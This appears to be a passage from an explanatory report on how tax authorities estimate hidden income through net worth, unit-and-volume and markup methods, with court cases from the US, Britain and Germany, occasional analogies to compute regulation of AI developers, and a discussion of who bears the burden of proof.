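The third safeguard requires the government to investigate any explanation from the taxpayer that it could reasonably check and that would establish innocence if true. If the government does not, the trial judge may treat the explanation as true and find the case too weak to go to the jury. The Hollands had said that some of their money came from selling two cafés in the 1920s and from exchanging gold at a bank in 1933. The agents checked neither claim, but the court excused them because, even if both were true, other evidence showed that the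 money was gone by 1946.

Courts have since required the government to check only leads that are timely and specific enough. One appeal court ruled that a doctor had offered his leads too late, on the eve of his indictment. Another said that the government need not follow every possible lead.

*Holland* was a criminal case, so the government had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court noted that in a civil dispute the tax authority's figure has some initial validity. Even so, the IRS includes the *Holland* requirements in its guidance for ordinary audits. Whatever the standard of proof, the accuracy of a net worth estimate depends on its opening figure and on the search for nontaxable sources of money.

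### Cash in the mattress

The Hollands' main defence was that they had spent old savings. They said they had $113,000 in cash when the period began, and had held $104,000 of it since before 1933. By their account, they kept it mostly in $100 bills, at various times in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box, and did not touch it until 1946. If so, nearly all of the apparent increase in their wealth was money they already had.

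Lawyers and auditors call this the "cash in the mattress" defence, and taxpayers can raise it against any of the three methods. Old savings can explain a high opening net worth, a cash deposit or a purchase that the taxpayer's declared income could not cover. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the government has great difficulty disproving such a hoard. An honest taxpayer who kept savings at home may have just as much trouble proving it, because there are no receipts for them.

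The government had no direct evidence against the Hollands' story, so it relied on how they had lived, and the jury rejected the story. In the late 1920s and the 1930s they lost a café business and ran up $35,000 in debts they never paid. They lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20. They lived apart for about eight years to save money, and for some of that time Mrs Holland supported herself and their son by working at a cinema. Holland's tax returns back to 1913 showed too little income for him to have saved such a sum. When the couple started buying property, they paid in instalments and in small bills, although the supposed hoard was mostly in hundred-dollar bills.

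The IRS is more cautious about using frugality as evidence than that verdict might suggest. Its manual warns auditors that living sparingly does not necessarily disprove a cash hoard, because some people save heavily by habit or culture. Unpaid debts are better evidence, since someone with $104,000 in a suitcase would be unlikely to let a creditor take their furniture over $92.20.

Investigating a couple's life over several decades is slow and expensive, so auditors try to settle the amount of cash at the first interview, before the taxpayer knows what the calculation will show. They first explain the difference between cash on hand, such as the float in a till, and accumulated funds, which are private savings in cash. If the taxpayer is vague, the auditor asks whether the amount was over or under $10,000 and narrows the range until they agree on a rough figure. The auditor also asks how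 the taxpayer saved the money, where it was, in what denominations, who counted it and who else knew. Auditors may ask all this before they have any sign of unreported income, because the questions are not among the techniques that section 7602(e) restricts.

Taxpayers find it hard to change an answer they have already given. In an example from the University of Illinois Tax School, a business owner called Bonnie says at her first interview that her cash stayed constant all year and that she had no untaxed income. The auditor later finds a gap of nearly $100,000, and Bonnie then says she remembers having $100,000 under her mattress. Her new explanation is hard to believe because it contradicts her earlier answer and closely matches the gap.

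Exaggerating can also backfire. Taxpayers who overstate the cash they held at the end of the year hurt their own case, because they must have obtained that money from somewhere. Some do it expecting it to help them. In another of the workbook's examples, the owner of a towing company hopes to deduct $50,000 that he says thieves took from his safe. He cannot show that he ever reported the money as income, so the auditor proposes to tax it.

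If the taxpayer will not answer, an investigator can calculate the most cash that the taxpayer could have held. The IRS gives an example that covers the six years before the starting point:

- The taxpayer received $105,000 from all sources and spent $50,000 on living costs, which left at most $55,000 to save or invest.
- His known net worth at the starting point was $72,000, but $20,000 of that was a house he had paid for before the six years began. He had therefore put $52,000 of the money into his other assets.
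- That leaves $3,000 as the most cash he could have had.

The answer is only as reliable as the assumption that he had no hoard when the six years began. It is more reliable to start from a date when the taxpayer's financial position is known, such as just after a bankruptcy that left him with nothing.

A developer might offer a compute regulator a similar defence. It could say that it had done much of a model's training before the period in question, or had built the model on an earlier one, so the chip time in the period is only a small part of the total. The regulator could limit such disputes by asking at the start which saved models the developer already had and how much compute it had spent on each.

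The defence matters only if cash is part of the calculation. If every deposit is a check from a customer and the auditor adds no cash spending, a cash hoard cannot explain the gap. The Justice Department criticises a 1974 trial in which the judge acquitted a defendant because the government had not established his opening cash. Only $2,300 of his roughly $200,000 in deposits was cash, and he would still have owed substantial tax if the government had left that cash out.

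## Reconstructing income from physical inputs and comparable businesses

With the last two of the five IRS methods, unit-and-volume and markup, the auditor estimates a business's sales from what it bought, such as flour, fuel or whisky, instead of tracing money. This requires knowing how the business turns its purchases into sales, and much of that knowledge comes from other businesses or from a brief look at this one.

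### Counting units

In its simplest form the unit-and-volume method multiplies two numbers:

gross receipts = units sold × price per unit

The IRS recommends the unit and volume method for businesses that sell a few kinds of product at fairly steady prices, and its auditors have used it on takeaway pizza shops, coin-operated laundries and mortuaries. Auditors rarely know how many units a business sold, so they calculate the number from something the business had to buy.

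In *Maltese v. Commissioner* (1988), the US Tax Court accepted the IRS's estimate of sales for a pizza restaurant that had no adequate records of its sales or costs. The IRS describes the case in *Pizza Restaurant*, an undated guide for its auditors. The restaurant did not bank all its takings and paid some bills in cash. The IRS used suppliers' information to find out how much flour the restaurant had bought, estimated how many crusts 100 pounds of flour would make, and multiplied the number of crusts by the average price of a pizza.

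Suppose a pizzeria's suppliers sold it 10,000 pounds of flour in a year, and 100 pounds makes 150 crusts.

- The flour makes 15,000 crusts.
- An allowance of 5% for waste leaves 14,250 pizzas.
- At $12 each, the pizzas bring in $171,000.

A yield of 150 crusts means about 10.7 ounces of flour in each one. If this pizzeria makes a thicker crust with 12 ounces, 100 pounds yields only 133 crusts and the estimate falls by $19,000 to $152,000. In *Maltese*, the IRS took its information from retail chains without comparing their pizzas with the restaurant's. The court criticised it for that but still ruled in its favour.

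In *Salami v. Commissioner* (1997), the Tax Court approved a similar calculation for a cab driver, based on the fuel he had claimed as an expense. The price per gallon converts that expense to gallons, the cab's fuel economy converts gallons to miles, and an occupancy rate gives the share of those miles driven with a paying passenger. With invented numbers, $3,600 of fuel at $1.20 a gallon is 3,000 gallons. At 20 miles per gallon, the cab covers 60,000 miles. If it carries a paying passenger for half of them at $1.50 a mile, the driver takes in $45,000 in fares.

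If a driver exaggerates his fuel costs to cut his tax bill, he raises this estimate. In the example, every extra $100 of fuel adds $1,250 to his estimated fares. The occupancy rate is the weakest number because a driver without trip records cannot confirm or refute it.

Some of what a bar buys never reaches a customer. In *Stanoch v. Commissioner* (1959), the IRS assumed a fixed measure of liquor in each of a tavern's drinks and allowed a percentage for spillage. Such allowances can lower or raise the estimate of sales. The IRS's pizza guide takes the number of glasses in a keg from beer distributors, who had already allowed for foam and spillage. For soda, it assumes that a 12-ounce cup holds 10 ounces of drink, so a tank of syrup, which makes 3,840 ounces, fills 384 cups. If the cups held 12 ounces of drink, the tank would fill 320, and the assumption would overstate soda sales by a fifth.

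### Pizzas in the laboratory

*Pizza Restaurant* describes a project on family-run pizza restaurants in which the IRS's Providence district, in Rhode Island, measured the pizzas. Many owners destroyed their till tapes as soon as they had checked them for employee theft. The district wrote to every known pizza supplier in the state and asked what it had sold to each restaurant. The restaurants' own invoices were not reliable enough to use instead. One owner had understated purchases by more than $50,000 so that his ratio of profit to sales would still look normal after he hid some of the sales.

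Agents then bought a large and a small plain cheese pizza from each restaurant, partly cooked, and took them to a food laboratory the same day with a signed record of who had handled them. The laboratory weighed the flour, cheese and sauce. The guide gives this example:

| | Flour | Cheese | Sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 12,000 lb | 9,000 lb | 800 cans |
| Purchases in ounces | 192,000 | 144,000 | 84,000 |
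| Average ounces per pizza | 9.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Pizzas | 20,210 | 20,571 | 21,000 |

The agent multiplies the lowest of the three results by the average menu price of $6, which gives $121,260. The Providence district also allowed 10% for spoilage, which would reduce the total to about $109,000. A large gap between the results for the three ingredients suggests that the agent has missed a supplier or that the owner bought something for cash. The agent can also check the results against the number of pizza boxes, once the agent knows what share of customers eat in.

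The calculation assumes the restaurant sold equal numbers of large and small pizzas, which is unlikely. The resulting error is fairly small because a large pizza uses more flour and also costs more. Suppose a small pizza contains 6 ounces of flour and sells for $4, while a large one contains 13 ounces and sells for $8. With the same amount of flour, a restaurant that sold only small pizzas would take in $128,000, and one that sold only large pizzas would take in about $118,000. Both are within 6% of the guide's figure.

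A more serious objection is that agents bought the samples during the audit, and the owner might have used a different recipe in the year being audited. But the calculation also leaves out toppings, pasta and salads, which would increase the total. The IRS still advised its agents to confirm the result with a second method, such as an analysis of bank deposits.

### Adding a markup

The markup method needs no recipes. It starts from the cost of the goods the business sold:

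sales = cost of goods × (1 + markup)

A liquor store that paid $100,000 for its stock and marks it up 60% has sales of $160,000. Its gross profit of $60,000 is 37.5% of those sales. Auditors and trade publications use both percentages, which are easy to confuse. An auditor who mistook the 37.5% for the markup would estimate sales of only $137,500.

The method works best when the auditor can group purchases by markup, and the IRS recommends it for businesses such as liquor stores, taverns, petrol stations and jewellers. If the cost of goods may also be understated, the auditor can issue a summons for the suppliers' records.

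The percentage can come from the business's own data, for example by comparing its invoices with its price list (an internal comparison), or from figures for similar businesses (an external comparison). The IRS requires its auditors to use the taxpayer's actual markup if they know it. Otherwise they may use trade publications or data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Courts have accepted external figures in several cases. In *Barragan v. Commissioner* (1993), the IRS combined a supplier's deliveries to a petrol station with retail prices from an independent market survey. In a 1929 case about a poultry company with no books, the Board of Tax Appeals approved a net income of 4% of net sales.

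A taxpayer can challenge a figure based on other businesses by showing that those businesses differ from their own in size, location, merchandise or pricing policy. The IRS tells its auditors to accept plausible explanations for a markup that differs from the national average. Under section 7491(b) of the tax code, the IRS bears the burden of proof on any income it reconstructed solely from statistics about unrelated taxpayers.

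### Projecting a short period

An auditor who cannot examine a whole year may examine a few weeks and project the result. HMRC did this for Akhtar's off-licence by raising his declared sales by a fixed percentage, called the uplift. The IRS did this for Heyman and Golden by applying one average daily figure to every day.

The two approaches can produce very different totals. Suppose a seaside café declares sales of $15,000 for June and $120,000 for the year, and the auditor reconstructs June sales as $20,000, one third more than declared. Raising the declared annual sales by one third gives $160,000, while multiplying the reconstructed June sales by twelve gives $240,000.

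The uplift assumes that the café hid the same share of its sales all year, while the flat projection assumes that June was a typical month. The uplift is much safer for a seasonal business, because it keeps the pattern of busy and quiet months in the declared figures. But it can't be used for a business that declared nothing, because it needs declared figures for the other months.

Neither calculation can make up for an unusual sample. HMRC's count at the Brough takeaway fell on a Friday soon after a price rise and a leaflet drop, and the assessment failed. Sampling several periods in different seasons would reduce the risk but lengthen the audit.

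### The Hamburg discotheque

A German case about a Hamburg discotheque involved all of these methods. In its judgment of 18 June 2025 (X R 19/21), the Federal Fiscal Court (BFH) also ruled on poor till records.

The discotheque took money at up to five open cash drawers in 2013 and 2014. Staff wrote each night's total on a slip of paper, but the owner could produce these slips only for some days. So a tax examiner checked the drinks sales for January to May 2013 by calculating what the drinks delivered by suppliers in those months would have earned at 2015 menu prices. The owner had declared only 42.61% of that amount. He blamed spillage, staff drinks and free drinks for customers, but had no documents to prove it.

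The examiner allowed 10% for all three and estimated the drinks sales for both years, which implied a markup of 554.8%. He then used the drinks estimate to add amounts for entrance fees and the cloakroom.

In 2019 the Hamburg finance court agreed that the tax office could estimate the club's income, but did not accept the examiner's calculation. He had assumed how much liquor went into each cocktail, although recipes changed with the customers' tastes, and he had ignored the "jumbo cocktails" that the club sold at reduced prices. The court also rejected the additions for entrance fees and the cloakroom as implausible and arbitrary. It chose its own markup of 300% for drinks.

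The Hamburg court based its 300% figure on the *Richtsatzsammlung*, benchmark tables that the federal finance ministry publishes each year from tax audit results, and on a tax office's internal report that put discotheque markups between 280% and 600%. The Federal Fiscal Court set the judgment aside in 2020 because the Hamburg court had not shown the owner the report. The Hamburg court then shared the report with both sides and reached 300% again, this time relying on the ministry's tables alone.

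The figures in the case differ widely, as the sales they imply for every €100 of drinks bought make clear:

| Source of the markup | Markup | Sales per €100 of drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's declared figures, 2013 | 148.5% | €248.50 |
| Owner's declared figures, 2014 | 213.9% | €313.90 |
| Examiner | 554.8% | €654.80 |
| Hamburg finance court | 300% | €400 |
| Ministry's range for restaurants, 2013 | 186–400% | €286–€500 |
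| Ministry's average for restaurants, both years | 257% | €357 |

The declared markup for 2013 was below the official range, which the Hamburg court took as support for its estimate. The owner appealed again, arguing that the tables were statistically worthless and that the tax office should add no more than 5% to his declared figures.

### The binding part of the judgment

The Federal Fiscal Court overturned the 300% estimate and sent the case back to Hamburg for a third hearing. The tax office was entitled to make an estimate, but the Hamburg court had not properly explained the one it chose.

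Tax offices and finance courts are in principle free to choose a method, and a taxpayer has no right to any particular one. But an estimate is meant to come as close to reality as possible, so they must prefer the method that is more likely to give the right result with reasonable effort. An internal comparison usually ranks above an external one because hardly any two businesses are alike.

The Hamburg court had abandoned the internal comparison too quickly. It could have asked the owner for the real cocktail recipes if it needed them. It could also have deducted an amount for the jumbo cocktails and kept the rest of the examiner's calculation. If the owner could no longer produce the recipes, he would have had to accept the resulting uncertainty.

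A court that uses an external comparison must choose businesses in the same trade, of similar size, location, organisation and clientele, or explain why the comparison works anyway. The ministry's list of businesses that count as restaurants includes pizzerias, beer houses and wine bars but no discotheques. The Hamburg court compared the club with restaurants because both sell drinks. The Federal Fiscal Court objected that people can go to a discotheque without drinking, and that discotheques also earn money from entrance fees, which probably affects their prices. Many of this club's customers were minors, whose budgets differ from the average diner's. The internal report that the Hamburg court had first relied on also warned that restaurant rates do not carry over to discotheques.

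The owner may gain little from winning. The tax office had already cut its bills to match the 300% markup, and the Federal Fiscal Court held that the third hearing cannot raise them again. But the court prefers the examiner's method, which the tax office maintains gives a markup well above 300% even without the cocktails. If so, the new estimate could leave the bills unchanged. The court added, without binding the Hamburg judges, that the obvious next step was to recalculate from the January to May purchases. It also suggested that the owner would have to prove any free drinks, and that someone with such poor till records may have to accept a rough estimate.

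### Doubts about the benchmark tables

The most widely applicable remarks in the judgment are also not binding. In 57 paragraphs, the court explained why it seriously doubted that the ministry's tables, in their current form, were fit for estimating anyone's income. It summarised these doubts in the headnotes, the short statements of law at the top of a judgment, where a reader could easily mistake them for part of the decision. Earlier rulings, including some by the same court, had accepted the tables in principle.

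The ministry had joined the case to defend its tables. Each year the tables draw on about 5,000 audit results from all 16 German states, covering some 75 trades. For each trade, the ministry publishes an average and a range that contains about 80% of the audited results. The ministry relied on a 1985 expert opinion by a mathematician who was one of the tax administration's own auditors. By his method, a sample of 100 businesses gives about 97% confidence that at least 70% of all businesses in the trade fall within the range.

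That calculation is valid only for a random sample, as the 1985 opinion and the ministry acknowledged. The businesses in the tables are ones that tax offices were auditing anyway. The tax office and a ministry representative said at the hearing that local officials put some businesses forward and a computer picks others at random, but staff then drop any that do not seem worth auditing. The commission that compiles the tables asks for random selection but does not know whether the tax offices comply.

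Statisticians call this problem selection bias. It occurs when the chance of entering a sample depends on the quantity the sample is meant to measure. Suppose a region has 800 restaurants with a markup of 200% and 200 with a markup of 300%, so the true average is 220%. If officials audit 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, perhaps because the second group is in busy city centres, the sample contains 40 restaurants at 200% and 80 at 300%, with an average of 267%. Auditing twice as many restaurants in the same proportions would not reduce the error.

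The owner complained about both sample size and selection. He pointed out that in 2015 the state of Saxony had used audits of only 27 of its 4,761 restaurants. The complaint about size was the weaker one, because a small share of a large population can still give a good estimate if it is chosen at random. The court's doubts were mainly about selection, and the same question would arise if a compute regulator took a typical utilisation from the developers that happened to publish theirs.

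The court's other main objection was that the ministry leaves out every business that made a loss. The ministry argued that these are not normal businesses and that including them could produce negative rates. The court was not convinced, at least for markups. A restaurant that loses money usually does so because rent and wages exceed its gross profit. It still sells its food for more than the ingredients cost, so its markup may be low but will be positive. The ministry also discards the lowest and highest 10% of markups in each trade, so it trims the bottom of the range twice, which raises the published figures. The court could not tell by how much, because it had no figures for the excluded businesses.

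The court was less critical of other exclusions. It considered it reasonable to leave out large companies and businesses with sales below €10,000, provided that nobody applies the tables to them. The ministry also does not correct the tables when a taxpayer later wins a reduction on appeal. The court accepted this as necessary for publishing quickly, but thought officials might need to make a deduction to compensate.

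Even with a properly random set of tables, officials would find it hard to choose a figure, because some of the ranges are very wide. In the 2014 tables, the markup for shops selling phones and telecommunications equipment runs from 43% to 1,900%. Officials often chose the average, which the ministry had described as generally the closest to the truth. The court objected that the average for a trade shows nothing definite about any one business in it. It proposed that officials first narrow the range using facts about the business, such as its customers and local prices, and then justify a figure within it.

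Local prices affect markups more than the ministry had claimed. Restaurants across Germany pay similar prices for ingredients, but those in expensive areas charge much more because their rent and wages are higher, so they have larger markups.

The court did not want to abolish the tables, but under its ranking they would be appropriate essentially only for businesses whose records are too poor to support an internal comparison. Auditors need some external comparison in those cases, and the tax office had a fair point that someone who keeps no proper books must put up with some inaccuracy.

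According to PwC's *Kein Anspruch auf Information über die der Richtsatzsammlung zugrunde liegenden Unterlagen*, the Federal Fiscal Court ruled in May 2025 that a freedom of information law gave taxpayers no right to see the papers behind the tables, because the committees that set the rates must be able to deliberate in confidence. But under the discotheque judgment, if the tax authorities cannot or will not answer a court's questions about how they collected the data, the data count for less as evidence.

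### The ministry's response

Since the judgment appeared in September 2025, the ministry has issued two new sets of tables, Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Richtsatzsammlung für das Kalenderjahr 2024* (2025) that December and Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Richtsatzsammlung für das Kalenderjahr 2025* (2026) the following June. In both, the ministry tells officials to give priority to an internal comparison, and it has replaced its old advice about the average with the court's two steps, in almost the same words.

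The introductory notes to both sets do not answer the objection about sampling. The ministry still describes the rates as the results of numerous audited businesses and does not mention random selection. In the 2025 notes, it removed the term "normal business" from several rules on wages and expenses without explaining whether loss-making businesses now count.

Berliner Steuergespräche's *BFH-Entscheidung zur Schätzung nach der amtlichen Richtsatzsammlung*, a set of slides on the judgment, notes that the remarks have no direct legal effect. When the speaker prepared the slides, the court's other chambers that deal with estimated sales had not yet responded. If they adopt the same view, tax offices could lack usable tables for years, since collecting a new sample takes time. The speaker thought a random sample would require only modest effort because the tax administration already has the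 necessary structures. He suggested that, until it has one, officials should keep using the existing tables where no other method is suitable, and reduce the figures in individual cases.

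## How the burden of proof falls on the taxpayer

An estimate built from deposits or flour is rarely exact, so the outcome of a dispute can depend on who has to prove what. The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production, which some courts call the burden of going forward, is the duty to bring enough evidence for a reasonable judge to decide in one's favour. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge once all the evidence is in, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

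The man who sued his dry cleaner over a lost coat had both burdens. His testimony met the burden of production, and without it the cleaner would not have needed to respond. He lost because he did not meet the burden of persuasion.

American taxpayers normally have both duties too, although it is the IRS that wants more money.

### From notice to judgment

A US income tax dispute usually reaches court after the IRS sends a notice of deficiency, a letter stating how much extra tax it thinks a person owes. The taxpayer can then petition the US Tax Court without paying the tax first. *Algarawi v. Commissioner* (2026), a Tax Court case, shows each step that follows.

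Jabir Algarawi of Arizona prepared 1,294 tax returns for clients in 2020 and 1,953 in 2021. He reported receipts of about $12,500 from this business each year and kept no proper books. A revenue agent analysed the deposits in his and his wife's bank accounts and found unreported receipts of $72,130 for 2020 and $93,614 for 2021. The IRS sent the couple a notice in January 2024, and they petitioned.

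At this point the presumption of correctness applies, so the IRS figure stands unless the taxpayer proves it wrong. Courts usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Welch v. Helvering* (1933) for the rule, although that case did not involve hidden income. Welch, a grain agent, had been an officer of a company that went bankrupt. He paid about $47,000 of its debts over five years to win back its customers, and deducted the payments as business expenses. The tax authority refused the deduction. Justice Cardozo wrote that the authority's ruling "has the support of a presumption of correctness" and that Welch had to prove it wrong. He cited two earlier cases but gave no reasons.

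Placing the burden of proof on the taxpayer is easier to defend for deductions than for hidden income. A taxpayer who claims a deduction can keep the receipt to show that he spent the money, but when the IRS alleges hidden income, he has to show that he never received it.

Some appeal courts therefore require the IRS to produce a little evidence of its own before the presumption applies. In *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner* (1979), the IRS alleged that Johnny Weimerskirch had $24,608 of unreported income from selling heroin, but it offered no witnesses or other evidence at trial. The Tax Court upheld the bill because he had not rebutted the presumption. The Ninth Circuit reversed because nothing in the record linked him to heroin sales. It drew on similar rulings by the Third and Fifth Circuits about gambling income.

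This requirement is easy to meet. The Tax Court applied it to Algarawi because the Ninth Circuit covers Arizona, and the analysis of his deposits satisfied it. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Sustains Deficiency Determination for Unreported Form 1099-NEC Income* (2026) describes a taxpayer who did not report $15,206 of freelance pay. The payers' reports to the IRS were enough because he did not dispute them.

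Algarawi then had to prove the figure wrong by a preponderance of the evidence, the American term for the balance of probabilities. He said the deposits were donations. He prepared returns free for refugees, who put money in a box outside his office, and members of a Facebook group sent him money for families in need. He had deposited it all in his personal account and kept no list of donors or recipients. At trial he offered six letters of support, all written in the previous three weeks.

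The court objected that the letters were late and were hearsay, meaning statements by people who did not testify in court. It said they would not have helped him anyway, because they did not settle whether the deposits were taxable. He had no other evidence tying particular deposits to particular families. He lost because he could not show which deposits to exclude, though the court did not question his wish to help refugees and never found that his account was false.

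### What happens when the taxpayer has some evidence

American courts have disagreed about what a taxpayer gains by producing evidence. Felix Benítez Rexach, who built harbours in the Dominican Republic for the dictator Rafael Trujillo, reported a profit of 10% on two contracts for 1959. An IRS engineer inspected some of his projects, interviewed workers and suppliers, and concluded that costs were at most 45% of what the contracts paid. The IRS then claimed that his profit was 57.5%. Rexach relied mostly on his memory. The trial judge thought Rexach only had to produce some evidence that the IRS figure was wrong, and that the government then had to prove the income. The judge ruled for him on almost everything.

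In *United States v. Rexach* (1973), the First Circuit appeals court held that the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade the court both stay with the taxpayer throughout. It had already criticised the word "presumption" for misleading judges into thinking that any contrary evidence moved the burden to the government. It sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether Rexach had misunderstood his burden and should be allowed to add evidence.

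Morris (1999) explains in *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*, a briefing for Congress, that in practice a taxpayer rebutted the presumption by bringing enough evidence for a reasonable judge to find for him. He still had to persuade the court, and if the evidence was evenly balanced, the government won.

*Do Mixed Questions of Fact and Law Have Component Facts and Law* (2025), a post on the tax lawyer's blog Federal Tax Procedure, notes, however, that judges and juries seldom find the evidence evenly balanced, so the burden of persuasion decides few cases. The burden of production matters more to a taxpayer like Algarawi, who had very little evidence that a court could use.

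### Section 7491

Congress changed the rule in 1998, partly because of one member's tax case. The Tax Court had ruled that James Traficant, an Ohio congressman, had to prove the exact amount of the bribes the IRS wanted to tax, even though a jury had acquitted him of crimes. He had refused to answer some of the IRS's questions, and his silence did not count as proof. According to Tax Notes, a tax news publisher, he then made moving the burden to the IRS his personal crusade. Another supporter of the change told Congress that a citizen was "guilty until proven innocent" only before the IRS.

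Under section 7491(a) of the tax code, the IRS has the burden of proof on a factual issue if the taxpayer introduces credible evidence about it and meets these conditions:

- The taxpayer has substantiated the items that the code requires taxpayers to substantiate.
- The taxpayer has kept all the records that the code requires.
- The taxpayer has cooperated with the IRS's reasonable requests for documents, witnesses and interviews.
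- A company, partnership or trust has a net worth of no more than $7 million.

Morris quotes the congressional report that defines credible evidence as evidence a court, disregarding the presumption, would find sufficient to decide the issue if the other side offered nothing. A court can reject testimony it does not believe.

A taxpayer without records cannot meet the second condition, so section 7491(a) does not help most people whose income the IRS reconstructs. The Tax Court ruled it out for Algarawi in one sentence. The last condition would exclude almost any company that could afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, even one with perfect logs.

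Even taxpayers who do have records may gain little from section 7491's shift in the burden of proof. Dorf on Law's *The Burden of Proof and Tax Law* (2013) reports a 2008 study that found the change had made no difference to outcomes. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Medicaid Gross Receipts, Cohan Estimations, and the Limits of Professional Reliance* describes a Tax Court case that fits this finding. The court settled most issues on the weight of the evidence, without deciding who had the burden. On the others, the taxpayer had not brought the credible evidence that section 7491 requires.

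Morris had expected that the change might only help the taxpayer when the evidence was evenly balanced. She also thought it might hurt everyone else, since an IRS with more to prove might search more intrusively and ask for heavier record-keeping rules.

### Estimates from other people's statistics

Section 7491(b) covers income that the IRS reconstructed solely from statistics about unrelated taxpayers, whether or not the taxpayer kept records. It protects only individuals, so a company could not use it if the IRS estimated its sales from trade averages.

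The IRS made this kind of estimate in *Newman v. Commissioner*, a U.S. Tax Court case about tax years before the 1998 law. It knew little about the taxpayer, so it picked ten Bureau of Labor Statistics tables that it thought matched his age, race, household and region. It averaged the ten incomes in them and used the result, $27,851, as his 1988 income. It then raised that figure for inflation and billed him for tax on an income of $30,969 for 1990.

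Before section 7491(b), such a figure could carry the usual presumption of correctness. In *Tinsman v. Commissioner* (2001), the IRS had used the same bureau's data to estimate the wages of a man who filed no returns for 1995 and 1996. He offered no evidence, declined to answer almost every question and argued that his labour was a gift from God. The Eighth Circuit presumed the figure correct because the audit had begun before the section took effect.

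The word "solely" limits the protection further. Peymon and April Mottahedeh ran the Freedom Law School, which advised its customers to keep few financial records and file no tax returns. They followed this advice themselves from 2001 to 2006. The IRS assumed that they had earned what they spent. Using national averages for some kinds of spending and actual amounts for others, it estimated their income at between $44,757 and $83,629 a year.

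In *Mottahedeh v. Comm'r* (2014), a married couple argued that both parts of section 7491 put the burden of proof on the IRS. The U.S. Tax Court did not decide the point because the evidence favoured the IRS whoever had the burden. Customers' checks had gone into Mrs Mottahedeh's account, and one customer testified that he had paid her husband $22,000 in cash. The wording of section 7491(b), though, gives the IRS a good argument that adding some real spending to the averages is enough to keep the burden on the taxpayer.

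### How Britain and Germany differ

In Britain, once HMRC makes a valid assessment, the trader has to show that it is wrong, and judges require little for an assessment to be valid. In a 1987 case that HMRC quotes in its manual, the High Court said that an officer who gets only minimal information from a business does not need "the deductive powers of Sherlock Holmes". The assessment must still not exceed what the business could reasonably owe.

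The British rule is stricter on the taxpayer in one respect, because *Bi-Flex* requires the taxpayer to supply the right figure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected such a duty in *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935). Taylor had paid $96,030 for four utility companies and exchanged them for two classes of shares in a new holding company, which later paid him $99,000 for one class. He treated all $96,030 as the cost of those shares and reported a gain of $2,970. The tax authority attributed only $48,771.16 of the cost to those shares, which made the gain $50,228.84.

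Taylor showed that this division was unfair but could not show what a fair one would be. The government argued that he therefore had to pay its figure. The court refused to make him pay a tax he had shown he did not owe, and sent the case back so that the Board of Tax Appeals, the Tax Court's predecessor, could hear evidence about a fair division.

The difference is smaller in practice than it looks because, as the court remarked, evidence strong enough to overturn an official figure usually also shows the right one. The court also accepted that a taxpayer who has paid and sues for a refund must prove the amount, because he is the one asking for money.

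German finance courts must investigate the facts themselves and can make their own estimate, as the Hamburg court did when it chose its own markup for the discotheque. The burden of proof matters only for facts that remain unclear after that. The tax office then bears the risk for facts that increase the tax, and the taxpayer for facts that reduce it. The club's owner would therefore have to prove any free drinks he claimed, but he can have a bad estimate set aside without supplying a complete calculation of his own.

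### Why the taxpayer has the burden

In *Raleigh v. Illinois Department of Revenue* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court gave three justifications for putting the burden of proof on taxpayers. The government has a vital interest in its revenue, taxpayers have easier access to the relevant information, and the rule encourages them to comply voluntarily.

In that case, an Illinois company bought a plane and did not pay the state's tax on it. State law made a company officer personally liable if he was responsible for paying and wilfully failed to do so. By the time the state noticed, the company was defunct and its president was bankrupt. Nobody had affirmative proof that he was responsible or had evaded the tax wilfully. Illinois law put the burden of proof on him, so his bankruptcy trustee lost.

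The most common justification for putting the burden on the taxpayer is that he has better access to the facts. A shopkeeper knows his prices, customers and family loans, while the tax office has to find these out. The argument is weaker when the taxpayer can't get the evidence either. After Trujillo's assassination in 1961, the new Dominican government took Rexach's assets and records. The First Circuit acknowledged that the documents were hard to reach but still left the burden of proof on him.

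The First Circuit also wanted to support the duty to keep records. Suppose two cafés each sell $200,000 of food in a year. One keeps full books and declares all of it, while the other throws its till rolls away and declares $100,000. If the tax authority had to prove every sale, the second café would pay tax only on the sales officials could find, and the first would pay more because it had kept and declared full records. In *Johnson*, the gambling case, the Supreme Court similarly refused to let skilful concealment become an "invincible barrier to proof".

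Courts apply the same reasoning to evidence that a taxpayer has but does not produce. Raul Llorente, a New York bar owner, had spent far more in 1974 than the $6,079 that he and his wife acknowledged as income. He said the rest came from savings and loans and that he had bank books to prove the savings, but he did not produce them. In *Llorente v. Commissioner* (1980), the U.S. Tax Court assumed the books would not have supported him. The IRS had also counted cocaine it believed he had bought, and an appeals court partly reversed the decision in 1981.

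The First Circuit also reasoned that if the government had to prove its figure when it sued to collect a tax, people would do better to ignore their bills and wait. Morris similarly argues that someone who never answered the IRS would then be better off than someone who paid and sued for a refund.

Encouraging businesses to keep records is the strongest justification for putting the burden of proof on a business that never kept books or that destroyed them. It is a much weaker justification for a business that kept its books and lost them in a fire, since that business had already done what the rule is meant to encourage.

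### Proving a negative

The main objection is that an honest person may be unable to prove that something did not happen. Weimerskirch called four witnesses. His mother testified that she and her husband had given him at least $1,900 that year in wages, gifts and groceries. That accounted for some of his money, but no witness could have vouched that he never sold heroin. The Ninth Circuit said that even the most innocent person would find such a charge hard to disprove if the accuser did not have to present any evidence. It quoted a Fifth Circuit judgment that called proving a negative "frequently difficult in quite innocent circumstances".

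The courts' main answer is to require the IRS to first connect the taxpayer with the income, which protects people from unsupported accusations. A concurring judge in *Llorente* feared that this requirement would split trials in two, with one argument over who had the burden and another over the income. He thought the trial judge should simply hear all the evidence.

Taxpayers can also often prove a negative by proving a positive fact, such as the real source of a deposit. In the U.S. Tax Court case *Clinco v. Commissioner* (2026), the owner of a restaurant called MedCafe had told the IRS agent that about 10% of its income was cash. The agent used reports from card companies and other payers for the rest and added $228,929 for the cash. The owner then emailed her details of his own money he had put into the restaurant. The IRS accepted $82,242.18 of it and reduced the figure.

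He claimed to have put in more than $385,000 altogether but had no evidence for the remainder, so the court left it in the calculation. He also suggested that the IRS had confused MedCafe with another restaurant called Café Med. The court dismissed this as speculation, but noted that the IRS would have had to correct the calculation if he had shown that it still included nontaxable deposits.

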